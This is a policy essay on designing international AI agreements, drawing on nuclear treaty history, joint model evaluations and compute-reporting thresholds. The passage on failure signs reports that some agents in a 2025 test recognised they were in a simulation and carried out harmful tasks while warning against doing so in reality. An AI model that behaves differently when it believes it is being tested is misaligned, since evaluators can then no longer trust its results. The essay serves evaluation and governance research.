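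Thirty years later, nearly 180 states have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 whose ratification it requires are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. Each holdout can cite another's absence to justify its own, and none faces a date after which the treaty will take effect without it. The United States did face such a date in 1997, with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

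The treaty's signatories still pay for a worldwide network that monitors the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions. About 300 of the planned 337 facilities are working, and the network detected all six North Korean tests. Between the treaty's signing in 1996 and the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons. The major powers had already stopped testing by 1996 and could design weapons using computers, so it is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty produced. The right to inspect a suspected test site will begin only when the treaty takes effect.

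The negotiators had a sound reason for wanting every country on the list, but they applied the requirement to the whole treaty. They could have let the test ban start among willing states and required all 44 countries only for duties that were worthless without full participation. India's neighbours and rivals might then have faced a treaty in force instead of one postponed indefinitely. However, the nuclear powers might have refused to give up testing while others could continue, so a lower threshold could also have produced a treaty without them.

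### Gift baskets at the Nuclear Security Summits

President Barack Obama invited the leaders of 46 other countries to Washington in 2010 to discuss keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Three more summits followed, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Each adopted a mild joint statement by consensus. Individual countries made more specific promises, which officials called "house gifts". From 2012, groups of willing countries also made specific joint pledges, which became known as "gift baskets". About a dozen baskets were offered in Seoul, on subjects such as smuggling, transport security and the replacement of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb.

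The most ambitious basket came in 2014, when 35 of the 53 countries at the summit promised to build the IAEA's security recommendations into their national rules and to invite outside experts to review their arrangements. China, India, Pakistan and Russia did not join. The sponsors then had the IAEA circulate the text to all its members so that countries that had never attended a summit could also sign up. Jordan joined this way, and China and India followed in 2016. Pakistan and Russia did not, and Russia did not attend the last summit.

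Governments appear to have kept most of their promises. By early 2012 they had fulfilled about 80% of the 67 national pledges from the first nuclear security summit, according to an outside count. The White House reported in 2016 that countries had carried out nearly three-quarters of the more than 260 pledges made at the first three summits. These totals depend heavily on what governments chose to report, and governments planning a summit announcement often pick a project already under way.

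Physical removals are better evidence. Between 2009 and 2016, fourteen countries and Taiwan got rid of all their highly enriched uranium. Ukraine shipped out the last of its stock in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit. An American programme was already removing such material before the summits began, so the summits probably sped up the work more than they started it.

The summits also helped a binding treaty gain ratifications. A 2005 amendment extended the main agreement on protecting nuclear material, which had mainly covered international transport, to the use and storage of material within a country. Fewer than forty states had ratified the amendment when the leaders first met. It reached the required 102 in April 2016, a week after their last meeting. Regularly having to say what they had done seems to have prompted governments that had no objection to the amendment but had been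 slow to ratify it.

This format had two weaknesses. It left out military stocks, which make up more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material, because governments would not discuss them. Progress also depended on the attention of presidents. In 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that had ranked countries' nuclear security since 2012, found for the first time that conditions were worsening in countries that hold such material. An AI summit series could use gift baskets to start work on shared tests or incident reports, but a permanent body would need to take over the work before leaders lost interest.

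### When optional inspections help

Suppose two of a treaty's twenty members run secret programmes, and the treaty offers an optional inspection protocol. Fifteen honest states accept it. Three honest states refuse on principle, and the two cheats refuse because inspectors would catch them. Inspectors find nothing in the fifteen states that accepted, but the chance that a given refuser is cheating is now two in five, compared with one in ten for any member before the offer.

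An optional rule can therefore show other governments where to look, but its main defect is that it gives inspectors no right to look there. The history of the Additional Protocol closely fits this pattern. Making inspections the default would not fix this defect, since a government with something to hide would still opt out.

A compulsory inspection rule can miss the same states if they never join the treaty, as Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention before 2013. But avoiding inspection had greater consequences for Syria, which had to stay outside a nearly universal treaty and lose some trade. A member of the NPT can decline the Additional Protocol and still remain in the treaty with most of its benefits.

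Optional inspections are more useful when states are rewarded for accepting them. The IAEA can reduce routine visits to a state once the Additional Protocol has allowed it to conclude that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. The United Arab Emirates accepted the protocol as a condition of American nuclear cooperation, and Iran twice applied it while negotiating or receiving concessions. Access gained this way can be lost, as it was in Iran once the deal broke down.

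Governments can also leave a duty out of a treaty when they cannot agree how to verify it. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They settled on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. Radioactive fallout soon declined, but the two countries moved their tests underground and continued them for almost thirty years.

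Working on inspection methods first may narrow such disputes. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) credits this work with easing progress on arms control. The paper concludes that research on ways to verify AI agreements may suit cooperation between the United States and China better than some other safety research. Joint evaluations of whether models can help build weapons, for example, could expose secrets about the weapons. Under a separate research agreement, both countries could learn what an inspector would need to see without committing to accept inspections.

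Inspections should be part of the basic obligation if one hidden violation could undo the benefit for everyone, even if fewer countries join as a result. An optional review like the one in the 2014 gift basket is enough if a country that reports badly mainly harms itself, or if inspections are meant to help a willing government improve.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Proposals for AI treaties borrow heavily from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history and finds that most also stress large differences between the two technologies. Unlike uranium, which is physical and has few uses, AI is software with uses across the whole economy. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also changes faster than treaty bodies usually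 do, and governments agree less about its dangers than they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

Some researchers think that checks on computing hardware could make verification no harder than what arms control has handled before. Chips are tangible, and few companies can make the best ones. But chips are not radioactive, so at close range a hidden data centre is harder to detect than hidden nuclear material. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a trained model can also be copied and sent over the internet, and once that has happened, controls on the chips that trained it come too late.

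Hatz argues that the comparison is still worth making, because it is also useful to learn that a method that worked for uranium would fail for software. The political lessons may apply to AI better than the inspection methods do. Several of the works she reviews examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The NPT became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb. In a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in restraint.

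## Designing an agreement on model evaluations

Governments can cooperate on testing AI models without first agreeing on a balance of power. Some commitments require no restraint, and a country benefits from them whatever its rivals do. Others would delay a country's own companies while competitors went ahead. An agreement could include both kinds, but on different terms.

### What states would commit to

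| Commitment | What a state would do | What it gains by joining | What it may gain by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Use agreed tests, scoring rules and report formats | Results it can compare with other countries' | Almost nothing |
| Access for evaluators | Have its developers open their models to outside testers | Access to other countries' models, if they reciprocate | Its companies keep their secrets |
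| Published results | Release findings that would not help an attacker | Little, since anyone can read what others publish | It reads others' results and publishes none |
| Mutual recognition | Accept tests carried out in other member states | Its developers test once instead of several times | Full control over tests for its own market |
| Mandatory testing | Forbid the release of frontier models that nobody has tested | Safety, if its rivals do the same | Its companies release sooner |

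Shared methods and mutual recognition attract members without further incentives. Countries can easily free-ride on published results, but this does little harm because an institute that already tests models for its own government loses little by releasing its findings.

Access to models and mandatory testing are harder to agree on. Outside testers may learn how a model works, and each government would gain most if only its rival's companies had to wait for tests.

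### The international network and its joint tests

Government institutes that test AI already work on shared methods through an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Paris Declaration's signatories see a role for the network in making results comparable across regions.

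The network has published three joint tests, which its members designed mainly to compare methods, not to judge the models.

| Test | What they tested | Who ran the models | How far results agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model on school maths, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Maths scores within 2 points after debugging; reading scores 9 points apart |
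| February 2025 | Two open models on harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | AI and human graders disagreed on up to 18.9% of answers in a language |
| July 2025 | AI agents on fraud, data leaks and hacking | Singapore, United Kingdom, EU, Australia; France and South Korea ran variations | AI and human graders disagreed on 15–41% of the fraud and leak tasks, depending on the grader and language |

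In the first test, Singapore initially scored Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 89.9% on the maths problems, while the American institute scored it at 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the model's answers and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

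The gap on reading comprehension had a different cause. The British team gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. The American team had it reason step by step and refined the instructions, and it scored 82.7. Neither team made a mistake, but the American score was closer to the best the model could do. If an agreement had set a limit at 80, the same model would have exceeded it in the American test but not in the British one.

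Grading causes further disagreement. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the second test, the AI grader differed from human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and did worst in Japanese. They differed most often when a model gave a warning and then the harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

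The July 2025 test dealt with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that human graders also disagreed, for example over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing their name. On one set of hacking puzzles, raising one model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered its average score by 39%. The instructions for another puzzle gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, which caused four of its ten attempts to fail.

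Only the first test had several governments run the same benchmarks separately and compare their scores in detail. The other two mostly compared AI graders with people, so they are weaker evidence on whether two governments would reach the same verdict on a model. The models tested were also far less capable than today's. Members have gone further in pairs. Bucknall and colleagues cite a joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024.

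Membership of the network also doesn't mean that a country can run its own tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did in three joint tests. They found no joint test published after July 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the July 2025 test, but Singapore ran them. Canada's similar position suggests that a lack of money is not the whole explanation, and it is unclear from the records whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the test. Otherwise a country can't check the results it is expected to accept under an agreement.

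The network has since concentrated on guidance. In early 2026 its members agreed that evaluators should state their aims in advance, report uncertainty and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They did not agree on how much evaluators should publish or how flexible a standard report should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

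The network's first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It covers existing tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out most of the evaluations that matter for dangerous models, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. The members plan to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Governments could adopt the July document as a common method, but it is too narrow to serve as a safety standard.

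### The American company accord

The United States helped lead the network's first joint test but did not take part in the third. The teams testing hacking skills did, however, use code from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the country remains a member of the network. At home, the administration has relied on voluntary promises from companies.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" in the name refers to AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and have set dates in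 January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They will therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards those auditors are meant to apply.

Basu (2026) summed up the framework's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That may change, since the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

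The accord could still make an international agreement easier, because American companies will already have outsiders checking their work. Other governments would need to know that those outsiders are independent. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, proposes that no AI company should own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. The letter also proposes that evaluators disclose their methods and what access they had. An agreement could adopt these conditions for any organisation whose results members recognise. It would also have to specify what evaluators must check, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without testing what its model can do. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access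 is not evidence* (2026) similarly questions whether the access that companies have promised will produce useful results.

### Testing once instead of many times

Suppose m countries each require a test that costs t. A developer that sells in all of them pays mt. If the countries recognise one another's tests, it pays t and saves (m − 1)t. With five countries and a test that costs $2 million, the bill falls from $10 million to $2 million. The developer also saves time if the countries would otherwise have tested the model one after another.

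But recognition can let a weak test replace the strong ones. Suppose four of the countries have tests that catch 90% of dangerous models, while the fifth has a quicker test that catches 30%. Without recognition, the weak test affects only the fifth country's market. With it, every developer can use the fifth country's test, and the share of dangerous models caught falls to 30% in all five markets. Even an honest developer may choose the quickest test because it believes its model is safe. The fifth country may earn fees and attract companies, which gives the others a reason to relax their own tests.

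The European Union had this problem with medical devices. A manufacturer could choose among dozens of certifiers, and approval from any of them opened the whole EU market. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant. They gave it the same faults as an implant that its manufacturer had recalled, and found a certifier ready to approve it. The EU later had officials from several countries inspect certifiers together, and the number of certifiers fell.

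An AI agreement can guard against a lenient member by requiring members to recognise only tests that meet a minimum standard, such as catching at least 80% of dangerous models. Recognition also frees money for better tests. In the example, the common test could cost up to $10 million without leaving developers worse off than under five separate regimes.

Members also need a way to find out how well each test detects dangerous abilities. They could hide a dangerous ability in a model, send that model to every laboratory, and see which laboratories find it. Under accreditation, an outside body also checks that each laboratory has the staff, equipment and independence to do the work, repeats the check regularly, and can withdraw its approval.

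Governments can also accept each other's data while making their own decisions. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done this for chemicals since 1981. They accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the work follows common methods and quality rules, but each country decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. The OECD estimates that this saves more than €300 million a year. Some non-members, including India and Brazil, have also joined.

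Accepting each other's test results is probably the best place for governments to start, because they have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable. A strict country could use another member's results and still refuse the model. Countries already share chemical test results this way, but a chemical stays the same after the test, whereas developers keep changing their models. Each result should therefore name the version tested and lapse when the developer changes the model substantially.

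### What rivals can safely share

The network's members are mostly allies, so they can exchange methods that the United States and China might not. Bucknall and colleagues examined four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about other technologies.
- It could give the rival an opening for sabotage.

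The paper assesses these risks in four kinds of work: verification research, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluations. It judges the first two to be easier areas for cooperation than the last two. Protocols, such as definitions of an AI incident and written safety procedures, mostly record what both sides already know, although governments sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own companies.

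Evaluations are riskier partly because testers use elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some models. A rival that learns a new elicitation technique from a joint test can use it to improve its own systems. A rival that wants a dangerous ability can also use a good test of that ability as a target when developing its models. If the two sides run tests together, each may need privileged access to the other's models and testing systems, and could use that access to tamper with them.

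In the network's reading-comprehension test, different prompting, including elicitation, moved one model's score by more than nine points. This is a serious obstacle because two governments cannot fully compare their results without sharing some of the knowledge a rival would most like to have.

Rivals can still share part of the method. NAAIMES advises evaluators who compare models to use the same scoring rules throughout, but lets them adapt instructions to each model when they want its best performance. Rivals could likewise agree on scoring and report formats while keeping their elicitation techniques secret. But a government that wants its own companies' models to look harmless could test them half-heartedly. Requiring each side to report the number of attempts and the computing power it allowed would make this easier to notice, but would not prevent it.

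Rivals could also begin with subjects that reveal little, such as whether models produce false or biased content. Bucknall and colleagues consider this much less sensitive than testing for hacking skills. Their ranking is a judgement based on the technical features of each area rather than on actual projects. They did not set out to measure the benefits, so evaluations could still be worth the greater risk, and they say that governments need not avoid the harder areas.

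### A structure for each commitment

| Commitment | Best structure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | A module open to every state, which applies by default | The founders' habits become the rules |
| Access for evaluators | A plurilateral agreement among governments that host frontier developers, each opening its models in return | Few members, and rivals may offer only models that are already on sale |
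| Published results | Part of the shared-methods module, with sensitive findings kept to a smaller group | Each institute decides what counts as sensitive |
| Mutual recognition | A plurilateral agreement open to any state with an accredited laboratory | States without a laboratory cannot join |
| Mandatory testing | A package with mutual recognition, starting at a critical mass | A state that expects a large lead from skipping tests will still refuse |

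A single package of all five would be the worst choice, because a government that objected to foreign testers could delay a common report format, which almost everyone wants. Five unconnected agreements would not work well either, because states would probably join the easier ones and leave mandatory testing with few members.

Mandatory testing and mutual recognition do belong in the same package. Suppose mandatory tests would cost a country's developers $3 million per model in delays, and recognition would save them the $8 million from the earlier example. The country would gain $5 million by accepting both, but $8 million by accepting recognition alone. Its partners should therefore offer recognition only to states that make testing mandatory.

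These savings are too small to outweigh the lead that the United States or China might expect from skipping tests. For them, the testing duty would probably need a critical-mass clause that delays it until both have joined. A smaller group could start sooner by requiring tests for every model sold in its markets, including foreign models, much as members of the ship-pollution treaty apply its rules to every ship in their ports. This requirement would miss models that companies use only internally, and it would be hard to enforce against models that anyone can download.

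Countries without a laboratory need a way to join the recognition agreement. Several countries could share a laboratory, or richer members could pay for computing power and staff for several years at a time. Adan and colleagues found that all twelve African evaluation projects they studied depended on grants, credits or other support that would run out. If a country's laboratory closed when a grant ended, the country would also lose its accreditation.

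### Signs that the agreement is failing

An evaluation agreement can fail even while its members keep publishing reports, because results from tests with the same name may look comparable when the institutes used different settings and graders. Members can check for this by having several institutes test the same model separately each year and publishing the spread of scores. If the spread is wider than the gap between an acceptable score and an unacceptable one, they should suspend recognition of each other's results on that test.

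Members may also come to prefer tests that are easy to pass. The institutes acknowledged that the 2024 maths test was probably too easy, because the best models all scored so high that the results barely distinguished them. This did no harm in a trial of methods, but a regulator would have learned nothing about danger. NAAIMES also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards tests that a machine can score easily. If governments made only those tests compulsory, a developer could pass without anyone checking how its agents behave or whether its safeguards hold. Agents can also recognise when they are being tested. In the July 2025 exercise, some noticed that they were in a simulation and carried out harmful tasks while warning against doing so in the real world.

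The agreement should retire a test once the leading models all score near the top, and keep some questions private so that developers cannot train on them. If no model fails for a long time, the models may be safe or the tests may be too weak. The hidden-ability check, in which members plant a dangerous ability in a model and laboratories test it, can help settle which is true. If the laboratories pass that model, the tests are too weak.

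## Designing an agreement on compute reporting

Compute reporting can give governments earlier notice than model evaluations can, because a developer has to assemble thousands of specialised chips before it can train a frontier model for evaluators to test. Governments would have few companies to ask. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. But the reported figures also show a rival the size and location of a country's AI effort.

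### What governments could ask for

| What to report | Who would report it | What other governments would learn | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a threshold | Developers, and the cloud companies that rent them chips | Who is building a frontier model | Compare the two reports, and inspect records |
| Large data centres | Their owners or operators | Where computing power is, and how much | Satellite and infrared images, electricity use, visits |
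| Chip sales | Chip makers and sellers | Who is acquiring computing power | Customs records from both countries, and a registry of chip identifiers |

Training runs are the most direct sign that someone is building a frontier model, but a developer can hide a run by splitting it among cloud companies. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations evenly among four companies in four countries, so that each supplies 4 × 10²⁴. If the companies report only customers who use more than 10²⁵ operations, none of them will report the developer. If the threshold is 10²⁴, all four will, and their governments can calculate the total by pooling the reports. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend that cloud companies report how much compute each customer uses and verify customers' identities, as banks do.

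Data centres are easier to find than training runs but reveal less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about equally between research and serving its users. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent chips from abroad, so a data centre's location doesn't show who uses it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without information about cloud customers.

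Reports of chip sales would come earliest, and two governments can check each other's figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz writes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chips could also help confirm their own location. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to signals from servers in known locations. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers increasingly see such methods as a good way to detect smuggling.

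Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible check, followed by remote monitoring, inspections and finally devices built into chips. An agreement could therefore begin with chip sales and data centres, which outsiders can already check to some extent, and add training runs once cloud companies keep comparable records.

### Thresholds in European and American law

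Laws identify frontier models mainly by the number of operations used to train them. Running at about 40% of their top speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take roughly a month to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 would perform 10²⁵ in the same time.

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce risks, and document the compute used | Applies to new models since August 2025 |
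| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state | In force since January 2026 |
| US executive order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report training runs and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

Of the two laws still in force, only the European one requires developers to report their compute to a government. California's law uses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which companies have safety duties, and reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, used the same threshold, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

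The American federal rule came closest to what an international agreement would need. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on large computing clusters as well as training runs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, including from anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department finalized the rule. The White House accord with AI companies does not replace it.

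California's law took effect in January 2026, and under the AI Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models that August. The Commission can therefore demand compute figures from American companies that offer their models in Europe, even though there is no such federal rule in the United States. This power does not cover models that a company trains and uses only in the United States.

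### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched by one with the same abilities that takes 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. The operations needed would fall from just above California's threshold to well below Europe's.

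Some models near the frontier were already below the European threshold in 2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10²⁴. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that a small open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smaller model may be weaker at other tasks, but a threshold based on size would treat the two as very different.

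Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A model can also gain ability after training by using more computing power on each answer, and a count of training operations may miss this gain entirely.

The largest developers use more compute every year. If leading training runs grow fourfold annually, they will be 64 times larger in three years, and many ordinary models will have passed a threshold that only the leaders pass today. Lowering the threshold would cover capable models trained with less compute, but it would also produce even more reports about ordinary ones. Raising it would reduce those reports but miss more of the efficient models. Scholefield and colleagues therefore treat compute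 as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, and would let national AI institutes add other measures.

Drafters disagree on how often to revise the compute threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI above an agreed level of compute. Scholefield and colleagues report that the treaty's members would review the level at least once a year, while other researchers they cite want a review every couple of months. Members could not change the threshold that often if each change needed ratification. It should therefore go in an annex that members can change by vote, like the technical rules on pollution from ships.

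A badly chosen threshold also does less harm in a reporting agreement than in a ban. If it is too low, companies send some unnecessary reports, whereas a ban with the same threshold would stop harmless work. Governments that only want reports can therefore start with a low threshold and use the reports to learn where a limit would fall.

### A critical-mass example

Sponsors of a compute agreement might want it to take effect only when its members hold a given share of the world's AI computing power. The latest country estimates, from October 2026, put 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

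| Members | Share | Reaches 50% | Reaches 75% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% | Yes | No | No |
| United States and others holding 3% | 75% | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States and China | 82% | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States, China and others holding 8% | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except China | About 90% | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Everyone except the United States | 28% | No | No | No |

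None of the three thresholds can be met without the United States. It could meet a 50% threshold alone, so sponsors who chose that figure would also need to require a minimum number of countries. The United States and a few partners could meet a 75% threshold without China. Members could reach 90% without China only if every other country with AI chips joined, and even then a small error in the estimates could leave them short.

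The Carnegie Endowment has explored a computing coalition of democracies. On these figures, such a group led by the United States could easily reach 75%, but it would not reach 90% because part of the remaining 18% is in places such as the Gulf states.

If the threshold is near 90%, China's ability to block the agreement depends heavily on whether negotiators count operations or megawatts. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's computing power measured in operations, excluding smuggled chips, which is too little to block it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using the same group's data, reports that China's share of the electricity chips use is about 11%, which is enough. The share is higher by this measure because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work.

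Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's estimate of China's other computing power is right, China's share of the world total could be from about 9% to 17%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds because information about those systems is so limited.

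Sponsors need reliable compute figures to know when the agreement should take effect, but collecting those figures is the purpose of the agreement. They can solve this problem by writing a fixed list of shares into the text, as climate negotiators did when they based Kyoto's threshold on 1990 emissions. A fixed list also prevents a country from gaining a veto by building data centres during ratification. *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will hold 15% of the world's compute, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%. On those shares, the agreement could not meet a threshold above 85% without China.

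### The argument for one binding package

Most researchers who have drafted treaties on compute want limits on AI development as well as reporting. Their drafts set very different thresholds. The table includes three proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review: one by Tolga Bilge, one by Robert Trager and others, and one by the campaign group PauseAI.

| Draft | Rules begin at | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
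| Miotti | 10²¹ | A global cap, with an agency to enforce it |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Approval and monitoring, with a ban above 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may go further, with a ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | Licences for developers, and trade restrictions on states that are not certified |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Development continues only if evaluations permit it |
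| Scholefield and colleagues | AI institutes decide | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Their draft is the most complete. Besides the ban, it would require owners to keep any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small group of unmonitored chips could not easily be used to break the ban. The draft also restricts some AI research and allows penalties that start with sanctions and can escalate to other states disabling a country's hardware.

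Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder, conditional treaty, under which developers could continue above the threshold as long as AI institutes judged the risk acceptable. Cloud companies would report their customers' compute, and officials would monitor the chip supply chain to check that nobody had avoided an audit. In both proposals, American and Chinese membership is essential, and the purpose of reporting is to help enforce the limit.

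The case for putting limits, verification and penalties into one agreement rests on five premises:

1. A superintelligent system that its makers could not control would endanger every country, wherever they built it.
2. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce dangerous abilities, so a limit has to apply before the danger is visible.
3. A state that stops alone gives up its lead without removing the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would give way to the next competitor within a couple of years.
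4. Rivals will not accept each other's word. If owners could choose which chips to declare, Washington would assume that Beijing was hiding some, and Beijing would assume the same of Washington.
5. A limit on training can be evaded through better algorithms or by moving work abroad, so states must also restrict research and keep advanced chips from countries that refuse to join.

If all five hold, a treaty that contains only the limit will fail, because a state would give up an advantage without knowing whether its rivals had done the same, and without any way to stop those that had not.

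The danger from superintelligence is the most disputed premise. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and argue that even this would justify a halt. A government that considers the risk remote would see mostly drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI abilities and the American lead, but argue that limits would also reduce other dangers, such as AI-assisted weapons, so a government could support the limits for different reasons.

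The premise about distrust is stronger, because inspectors who relied on Iraq's declarations missed its secret nuclear programme. The premise about algorithms also has good support, because a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year would erode any limit that covers only compute.

The premise about catching up needs the most care because it may not hold for every country. Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team has since argued that partial adoption can work if members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access to them. American companies design most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A country outside such a coalition might be unable to train a frontier model. A limit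 therefore has to cover every state capable of training one, which is far fewer than all states.

Even if all the premises are right, it follows only that a limit needs reporting. To conclude that reporting also needs a limit, supporters of a package must show that separate reporting would do harm or make a later limit less likely.

Leaders could present a reporting agreement as a solution and move on to other subjects. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere eased public fear of fallout but did not stop underground testing. Reports could also alarm governments instead of reassuring them. A country that learned its rival had twice as much computing power as expected might build up its own faster.

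### The case for starting with reports

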